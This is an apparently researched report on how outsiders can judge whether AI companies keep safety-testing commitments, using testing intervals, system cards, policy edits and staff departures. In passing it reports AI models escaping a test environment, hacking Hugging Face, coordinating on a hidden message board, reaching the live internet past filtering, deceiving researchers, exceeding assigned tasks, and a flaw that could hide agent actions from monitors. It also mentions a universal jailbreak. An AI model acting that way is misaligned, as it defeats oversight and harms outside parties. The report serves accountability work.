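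When dates are vague, a careful accuser assumes the longest interval the dates allow. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), the British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, between 68 and 98 days later. These dates would clearly show a broken promise only if OpenAI had promised more than 98 days of testing before release. The testing also ran in repeated rounds across two products, so the interval is a better measure of how long the collaboration lasted than of how long the institute tested the final GPT-5.

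Release dates can be vague too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go to a limited set of organisations that day and to paying users "over the coming days". An agreement might count from either date.

If testers first see a model after its release, as critics said happened with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval is negative and the company has broken any promise of access before release. But no length of early access can break a promise of "up to" 30 days, like the one in the earlier example. The 30-day provision of Executive Order 14409 raises the same question of wording.

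### The reports of rushed testing in 2024 and 2025

Journalists have twice reported very short testing times at OpenAI. The Washington Post article *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test*, published in July 2024, described the launch of GPT-4o that May. Unnamed employees said managers had set the launch date and planned the party before they knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for testing catastrophic risks told the paper that the tests had been squeezed into a single week, but that this was enough time to complete them. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful.

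The interval method would have missed this. According to the GPT-4o system card, published that August, outside testers had worked with successive versions of the model since early March. An outsider would have calculated about ten weeks of access before the launch, which is correct for those testers but doesn't show what happened inside the company in the final week. That week didn't clearly break a promise either. The Post compared it with the voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House in 2023, which called for testing before release but set no minimum time.

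Citing eight people familiar with the process, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (April 2025) that staff and outside groups now got days for tests that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that its evaluation lasted six months before its release in 2023, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. For the upcoming model, o3, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI largely confirmed the shorter times but attributed them to automation and other efficiencies. The newspaper also reported complaints that safety tests often used earlier checkpoints, which OpenAI said were basically identical to the released versions.

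Dates have since become somewhat easier to find. SecureBio had 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, much more than the "less than a week" of 2025 and much less than the six months for GPT-4, but that figure comes from one group working on one kind of risk. Government testers disclose less about timing. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the British institute tested both models with their cyber safeguards disabled, but its abstract doesn't give the date the institute received them.

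### What outsiders knew about OpenAI's two pauses

The events of 2026 are a harder test of the method because OpenAI later disclosed some of what had been happening inside the company. In July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in a different model, the future GPT-6 Astra, and would slow that model's development.

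On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. The pause applied to the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense and gave no dates for it. Its largest planned training run was still on hold.

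Close observers might have guessed some of this, because an OpenAI employee had told the Black Hat security conference earlier that month that the company was "consciously slowing down research", as Axios reported. But nobody could have worked out from that remark which training had stopped, since several pauses overlapped. Right after the hack, OpenAI had halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused many jobs involving Astra until they met a stricter security standard.

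The reasons were also unclear. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quoted the company as saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face incident, covered some of Astra's training and was used to harden the company's systems. The two statements are compatible, because one is about the safeguards and the other is about the pause, but a reader in August could easily have got the wrong impression. OpenAI also disclosed that it had restarted the large run on 28 August.

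The second pause began with an incident on 20 September. An AI agent in training was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped that run and "subsequently" paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the decision to halt development came hours after another disclosure on 25 September. The full stoppage may therefore have lasted only about 6 days, rather than the 11 implied by the usual dates of 20 September to 1 October.

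OpenAI had said it would resume frontier AI training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During those three weeks, an outsider relying on the company's announcements would have thought training was still paused.

| Event | Date | When the public learned of it | Delay |
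|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Exact dates undisclosed | 18 August | Unknown |
| Restart of the largest run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| Stop of the run that reached the internet | 20 September | By 26 September | Up to 6 days |
| End of the second pause | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |
| SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra | 26 October | 2 December | 37 days |

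Release dates would have revealed none of this. GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, within about a month of the first warning, and OpenAI had not announced an earlier date. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company also launched two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the week before 29 September, around the time its most capable models were idle. A company can keep releasing models it has already trained while it trains no new ones.

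### Explaining a delay

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reported the decision in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, and Gangwar relayed details from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had planned the launch for October, but in internal tests the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

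OpenAI said it shelved the model because of the model's own test results, but outsiders might have guessed that the second pause was the cause, since the shelving came in the middle of it. If the company and the newspaper had both kept quiet, the clearest public sign would have been a skipped version number. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra, whereas the Sol line had a 6.1. That is weak evidence, since companies skip version numbers for many reasons.

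A delay alone could have several explanations besides safety. One is a shortage of computing power, which would probably also bring higher prices, tighter usage limits or delays to other models. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported that OpenAI released cheaper models that September and later priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. These lower prices are only weak evidence against a shortage, because an efficient model can be cheap even when chips are scarce. Safety work can itself cause a shortage. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

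Competition usually speeds up a launch, but a company might hold a model back until it beats a rival's. If so, the launch should include a comparison that the company wins. OpenAI did report that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But companies nearly always advertise some win, so this is very weak evidence that OpenAI held the model back. A pattern of launches timed to rivals' announcements would be stronger evidence.

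Product problems are the hardest to separate from safety problems, because a model that ignores instructions is both a bad product and a risky one. A company may also prefer to call a disappointing model dangerous. Results from outside testers who had used the shelved model would help show why the company shelved it, especially if they found it otherwise better than its predecessor.

If a government had asked for the delay, officials would have known about it early, and rival companies' models might have stalled at the same time. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay GPT-6 Astra. That is decent evidence that the government didn't request that delay, but it comes from the administration, which would have made the request. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes",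 which gives officials some reason to deny having requested a delay. The official's statement also doesn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra.

If OpenAI's explanation is true, it held back at least one model it had planned to sell because of its internal standard. A company that ignored its own rules would be less likely to give up a launch, so the shelving is evidence that the rules influence OpenAI's decisions. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI keeps its promises to governments, which may concern access and deadlines rather than the model's behaviour.

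GPT-6.2 Astra arrived 50 days later. On release day, outsiders had its prices, benchmark scores and system card, and could guess whether it was a repaired GPT-6.1 or a separate model. The end of the pause can serve as C, the earliest date for the final version, if the final training began only after 1 October. In that case, nobody can have tested the finished model for more than 47 days. The dates can't confirm when that training began, because OpenAI could have started from a checkpoint made before the pause and changed only the safeguards.

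### Models in use inside the company

The method needs a release date, but a company may use a model extensively before releasing it. Employees can use it to write code or run experiments for months, and a promise of testing "before release" may not cover that work. If the company never releases the model, the method has no date to use.

Some promises do cover this period. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" threshold, "irrespective of deployment plans". To check this from timing, an outsider would need to know when the model reached the threshold and when the safeguards began. OpenAI has disclosed that on 7 August it decided Astra might be at the Critical level and extended monitoring to all use of the model with tools. But Astra may have reached that level some time before OpenAI made this judgment.

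An AI model can cause harm while only its developer is using it. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face hack, and Forlini reported that the agents had cooperated for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that employees didn't know about. The hack became visible because it reached another company's computers. Internal use leaves no such trace if it harms nobody outside the company, or if the people it harms don't notice. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that OpenAI also resumed internal use of its most advanced models when it ended its second pause. The public again learned of this three weeks later.

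System cards can later provide some of the missing information. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) each have a section on internal deployment. But a card normally comes out with a release, so a model that is never released may never get one.

A more direct remedy is to let outsiders in. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026. Reuters reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot that places assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce on site. These assessors could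 record when employees first used a model and which safeguards were running that day. Publishing both would let everyone else apply the interval method to internal use.

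## What do system cards, policy edits and missing statements reveal?

Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own documents to learn who tested a model and what the testers received. Anyone can easily compare a system card with the previous one, or this year's safety framework with last year's, and see what the company added, reworded or dropped.

### Comparing versions

An evaluator first needs dated copies of the company's web pages. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, saves copies of web pages, and some watchdog groups keep their own. If the last copy with a sentence dates from 3 March and the first copy without it dates from 10 March, the company removed the sentence that week. Companies can stop the archive from copying their sites, so careful evaluators save important pages themselves.

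A program can compare two versions of a document line by line. It finds the longest series of lines that both versions contain in the same order, and marks all other lines as deleted or added. It doesn't show which changes matter. A moved paragraph appears as a large deletion and a large addition, whereas a change from "will" to "may" affects a single line.

Edits sometimes leave traces on a web page, but a company that rewrites a policy may not add a note explaining why. Fortune added one when it changed the headline of an article by Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The page's web address still contains what looks like the earlier, more accusatory headline.

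A checklist works better than line-by-line comparison for system cards, because each card is a new document. The evaluator lists the items in the last card, such as the outside testers, their dates of access and the safeguards in place, and looks for each one in the new card.

Text repeated from an earlier system card can also mislead readers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a coding model, but its security passage refers to model weights "used to power ChatGPT agent", a product from July 2025. OpenAI seems to have copied this passage. The same measures may well protect both models, but copied text is weak evidence that anybody checked them again for the new one.

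### What three OpenAI cards disclose about outside testers

OpenAI published its GPT-4o system card in August 2024, three weeks before the US institute announced its memorandum with the company. The card for the full version of o1 followed in December. The table shows how these two cards and the GPT-5.3-Codex card from February 2026 compare against a short checklist.

| Question | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
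|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested it? | More than 100 recruited testers, METR, Apollo Research | Recruited testers, METR, Apollo Research, the US and UK institutes | Irregular (a security firm), Apollo Research, the US and UK institutes |
| When? | Recruited testers from March to June; METR and Apollo Research after the first launch | Institutes before release, no dates | Institutes had "early access", no dates |
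| With what access? | Recruited testers had successive versions | Institutes had a version of o1 | Irregular and Apollo Research had a near-final version; UK AISI also had one with a blocking filter |

The institutes' appearance in the o1 card is modest evidence that OpenAI acted on the memorandum at least once. That card left out their results, but the later one includes some. UK AISI took about 10 hours of manual work to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works on many different requests. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak worked on about 78% of the forbidden requests OpenAI supplied. CAISI used the model to find new bugs in software made by other companies and by volunteers.

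Disclosing the jailbreak makes OpenAI's account more believable, because a company that wanted only to look cooperative could have thanked both institutes without mentioning it. But neither the o1 card nor the GPT-5.3-Codex card gives the date an institute received the model, so readers can't check whether OpenAI met a minimum period of access.

The checklist also shows why it matters which version was tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex reports 3,526 hours of red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the safeguards. The experts used GPT-5.2-thinking in December and GPT-5.2-Codex in January. OpenAI discloses this and expects the change of model to make little difference, because the experts were testing a separate filter, not the model. An outsider who missed that disclosure would think the testing was done with GPT-5.3-Codex.

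### When the testers publish their own findings

On 18 December 2024, 13 days after OpenAI released o1, the two institutes published a joint report on their tests of the model's abilities in hacking, biology and software development. The US institute found that o1 solved 45% of 40 hacking challenges, against 35% for the best of the other models it compared. A month earlier, the institutes had reported on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases, a result Anthropic probably would not have chosen to publicise.

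Both companies had already announced that the institutes tested these models before release, and the reports support this. The scores alone don't prove early access. The hacking challenges were public, and so was o1 by the time of the reports, so anyone could have produced similar numbers after the launch. The evidence of early access is the institutes' statement that they tested before release. The institutes are parties to the agreements and depend on the companies' goodwill, so they might be reluctant to criticize a company for giving access late, but a government body would take a real risk by inventing early access.

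The reports therefore make it very unlikely that either company withheld its model altogether. They don't show whether the companies gave access as early as the memoranda required, if the memoranda required anything. Corroboration has become rarer in the United States since CAISI paused its public reports, though UK AISI still publishes some of its tests.

### Scoring sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of promises with documents. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, including commitments on outside testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. Seven companies signed that July, eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in 2024.

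The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text. The promise to protect model weights, for instance, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it for their jobs. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own published documents showed that it had done what the passage promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports did not count, nor did anything published after 31 December 2024.

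Across 16 companies, this produced 480 scores. Two of the researchers assigned each score separately, recording a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. A disagreement rate of nearly a quarter is high for yes-or-no questions, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of it to the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 39%. Scores were lowest for securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. However, the paper's text lists Palantir among the zeros, while its detailed table gives Palantir full marks. If the table is right, the average is 23%, with 10 companies at zero. Most of the companies had published almost nothing on the subject.

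These results measure public evidence, not compliance. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven without any public evidence that it had. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

OpenAI scored zero in the study for detecting insider threats, but the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published 13 months after the study's cut-off date, mentions "Insider-Risk programs" among OpenAI's security teams. OpenAI might have set these up after the cut-off, or it might already have had them and not said so anywhere the researchers looked.

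High scores also need careful interpretation. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make neither got the points automatically. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored on sharing information with governments, and they got those points for signing memoranda with the US institute. This indicator is the closest to a confidential commitment, but it doesn't measure whether the companies carried out what they signed.

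This kind of scoring would be even less useful for a secret promise, because researchers can't turn a text they have never read into indicators, and a company forbidden to discuss its testing would score zero whether or not it complied. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment, perhaps six months after making it, and for a secret promise even a list of dates alone would be an improvement.

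### Pledges that companies weakened or removed

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on judgment. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, gathered evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June 2026. It organised the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

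Experts who graded AI companies' practices gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The highest grade in any single area was a B+, for information sharing. The experts judged how good each company's practices were, not whether it kept its promises, so a company that promised very little and did exactly that would still get an F.

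The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He wrote that the old rules put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities. He doesn't believe this led the company to make unreasonable decisions.

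A company that openly withdraws a pledge before the pledge applies has not broken it. An outsider who counted only breaches could therefore see compliance improve as the promises got weaker. But Karnofsky's account does affect how to read older system cards, because if a finding of danger would have forced a very expensive pause, a finding of no danger deserves less trust than it would from a company with nothing at stake. Outside testing matters most for models close to the threshold that would trigger a pause.

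The timing of an edit can also be informative. Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) observed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI issued version 2.0 of the framework right before it released o3. An edit just before a launch looks suspicious, so it is useful to check whether the old version would have stopped or delayed the launch. If it wouldn't have, the company may simply have been updating its paperwork for a new model.

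Companies sometimes delete commitments from their websites. In February 2025 Google deleted a list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. By July it had signed its agreement with the Department of Defense. The edit was a good clue to what Google would do next, though it didn't show that Google had broken its pledge.

A month after Google's edit, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency pages. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it remained committed to them and would add a section showing how its work matched them. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in January, which gave Anthropic a political reason to remove a Biden-era list whether or not it was still keeping the commitments. The removal is therefore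 very weak evidence of a breach.

### Missing cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that none was coming because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics thought OpenAI was lowering its standards, since GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than GPT-4o, which had a card.

The 2023 White House commitments partly support OpenAI's reason for not publishing a GPT-4.1 card. The version OpenAI signed covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company could release a lesser model without a report and keep its word. OpenAI's reason also implied that it would still publish cards for models it did consider frontier. Outsiders could check this, and two days later OpenAI released o3 with a card. The missing GPT-4.1 card is therefore better evidence that OpenAI read its obligations narrowly than that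 it broke a promise. It also shows how much a company gains by deciding for itself which models its commitments cover.

Google, which had already been late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, faced a similar complaint in February 2026. It had updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When The Midas Project asked about these evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests.

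A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along, so for seven days the public used a model whose evaluations it couldn't read. If so, Google's first answer was misleading. Google could still have kept its promise to evaluate the model, because the further tests might have been what the framework required. Outsiders had good grounds to say that the report was missing, but not that Google had failed to run the tests.

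### Watchdog complaints and the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Complaints are easiest to judge when the company has committed to a number. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. According to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. An outsider needs only two documents to see that xAI exceeded its limit, and can then check whether the framework exempted coding models.

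The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was harder to judge. OpenAI released the model on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as the company's first "High" risk model for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that under the Preparedness Framework this rating also required safeguards against the model misbehaving while OpenAI used it internally, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. A California law in force since January requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group said OpenAI might also have broken the law.

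The two sides agreed on most of the facts. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it reviewed the model's internal activity only after the event, which would not be enough for a formal report on internal safeguards. It also wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. According to the card, OpenAI had meant that these safeguards are necessary only when high cyber ability occurs together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

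Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher.

The method for unknown terms also works for disputed ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider gives the critics' reading a probability of 0.6 and OpenAI's 0.4. On the critics' reading, OpenAI was in breach. On OpenAI's, it was in breach only if the model did have long-range autonomy, to which the outsider gives a probability of 0.2. The probability of a breach is then:

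0.6 + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.68

Someone who gave the critics' reading only 0.2 would get 0.36.

Three passages in OpenAI's system cards favour the critics. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The GPT-5.3-Codex card also reports CAISI's observation that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. CAISI's experts were also involved, so this doesn't prove autonomy, but it makes 0.2 look rather low. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI predicted that its models would reach the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It then had nearly three months to clarify the framework before the question arose, but explained what the framework meant only in the card for the model in dispute.

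The complaint produced no quick official answer. California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The question returned in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that OpenAI had rated one of them, GPT-5.6, as High for cybersecurity, and that the models had reportedly worked on their own for days. If so, the framework required the safeguards on either reading, and OpenAI could no longer rely on the dispute over its wording. Critics also argued that the models had reached the higher "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had pledged to halt development. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this claim. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported the critics but conceded that the definition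 left room for dispute.

The California Department of Justice eventually investigated the hack, and announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The state sued in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

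If that is true, the system card from five months earlier contained a useful warning. In it, OpenAI wrote that its internal monitoring could not prevent harm because it worked only after the event. OpenAI may have changed the system by July, but an admission like this deserves more weight than the reassurances around it, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness. The lawsuit may bring out more about what OpenAI knew in July, but it may not settle what the framework required in February.

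## What do staff departures and former employees reveal?

A company chooses what goes into its system cards and policies, but it has less control over what its former employees say. A single departure is almost no evidence of whether a company keeps its commitments, and several departures from one team in a short time are only slightly better evidence. A former employee's statement can be strong evidence if the person identifies a rule and an occasion when somebody broke it.

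### How many departures are normal?

Suppose a safety team has 40 members and a yearly turnover of 20%, an invented but unremarkable rate. It loses eight people a year, or two a quarter on average. If people leave at a steady rate and independently of one another, the number leaving in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the probability of exactly k departures is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

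With λ = 2, the probabilities of zero, one and two departures are 0.135, 0.271 and 0.271, which leaves 0.32 for three or more. The team would lose three or more people by chance in about a third of quarters, and would have a 79% chance of at least one such quarter in any year.

To get a likelihood ratio, an outsider also needs the probability of the same departures after a breach. The table is based on the assumption that a breach would double the average to four departures a quarter.

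| Departures in a quarter | Probability at normal turnover | Probability if a breach doubles turnover | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.1 |
| 3 or more | 0.32 | 0.76 | 2.4 |
| 5 or more | 0.05 | 0.37 | 7 |
| 8 or more | 0.001 | 0.05 | 47 |

The larger ratios are too high because other events, such as a share sale, a rival's hiring spree or a popular manager's exit, also make people leave. If such an event doubles turnover in one out of five compliant quarters, the ratio for five or more departures falls from 7 to about 3.

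Colleagues also leave together. If everyone on the team left in pairs, the average would still be two departures a quarter, but the probability of losing six or more people would rise from 1.7% to 8%. Even if everyone leaves independently and every company keeps its promises, an outsider who watches five such teams for a year has a two-in-three chance of seeing at least one lose five or more people in a quarter.

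Some clusters of departures are too large to be explained by chance. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the company's staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had shrunk from about 30 to 16 within months. At 20% annual turnover, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, and the probability of losing 14 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. At 40% turnover, it would be about 1 in 30. Something had clearly changed at OpenAI, but we can't tell what caused the departures from their number alone. The company had been through a boardroom crisis the previous November and had dissolved one of its safety teams in May.

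### The promise of computing power

OpenAI had assigned that team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their resignations within hours of each other. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. An outsider who knew only that both men had left could not have predicted that their statements would differ so much.

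Leike's remark about computing power was the more useful one because it concerned a public promise. In July 2023 OpenAI had said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to this research over four years. Shortly after the resignations, Fortune reported, citing several unnamed people, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI had often refused its requests. Outsiders knew about the promise but could not see whether OpenAI was keeping it until people left. OpenAI technically still had three years to deliver the computing power, but it had dissolved the team that was supposed to use it.

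### When leavers have signed away their right to speak

Vox reported that same month that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth.

This changed what outsiders could infer from every quiet exit from OpenAI up to that point. Suppose ten former employees would know if the company had broken a promise, and each would independently have a 20% chance of speaking about it. All ten would then stay silent with probability 0.11, so their silence is fairly good evidence that there was no breach. If the agreement cuts each person's chance of speaking to 2%, that probability rises to 0.82, and their silence is very weak evidence.

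The agreement also made criticism from people who refused to sign it more credible. Kokotajlo refused even though he expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would give up that much to make claims they didn't believe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days of the report, OpenAI told former employees it would not enforce the ban on criticism unless the ban was mutual.

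Former employees still had the ordinary duty to protect confidential information. They can therefore call the company reckless but may not be free to say that it missed a deadline in a secret testing agreement, unless whistleblower laws protect the disclosure. Public resignation statements are likely to be general even when the writer knows of something specific.

### The GPT-4 test in India

One former employee's claim did concern a specific internal rule. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In June 2024 Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He had only heard about the test from others, but Microsoft eventually confirmed his account.

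A Microsoft spokesman denied it, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later reversed this, saying it had looked further and found that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It also confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

Outsiders saw some evidence of Microsoft's chatbot tests at the time. In November 2022 a Bing user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. But Microsoft had been testing chatbots under that name in India since 2020, using older models, so the complaint could plausibly have been about one of those. To recognize a breach, even someone who guessed that the model was new would have needed to know that the safety board existed, that its rules covered a small trial, and that nobody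 had asked for its approval. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal, even OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

Kokotajlo's claim was useful because he named a country, a product, a model and a missing approval, which gave Microsoft something definite to check. Microsoft may have believed its first denial, since a large company's press office doesn't know about every trial. A firm denial from someone who hasn't checked the records deserves little weight, and outsiders usually can't tell whether the speaker has checked.

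### What Coxon and Robinson alleged

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted his statement, in which he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. In the statement, he did not name any agreement, policy or test that either company had violated.

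In an interview with Axios the next day, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to "skip steps in the oversight process". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) similarly wrote that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, not fake.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere. His testimony slightly favours Anthropic on whether it kept its promises, because he was a harsh critic with a huge audience and still said he had not seen it cut corners in this way. The evidence is only slight because, in four months as a pretraining researcher, he may never have dealt with the government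 testing agreements.

Neither company immediately responded to Coxon's statement, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), but two senior Anthropic researchers did and mostly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development.

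If so many people who stay are frightened too, a departing employee's fear is poor evidence that the company broke a commitment. Employees could be just as afraid of what their company was building even if it kept every commitment. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team, may be an example. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he gives general risk and a new job at METR as his reasons. He thinks luck partly explains why Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, but he doesn't accuse the company of breaking a commitment.

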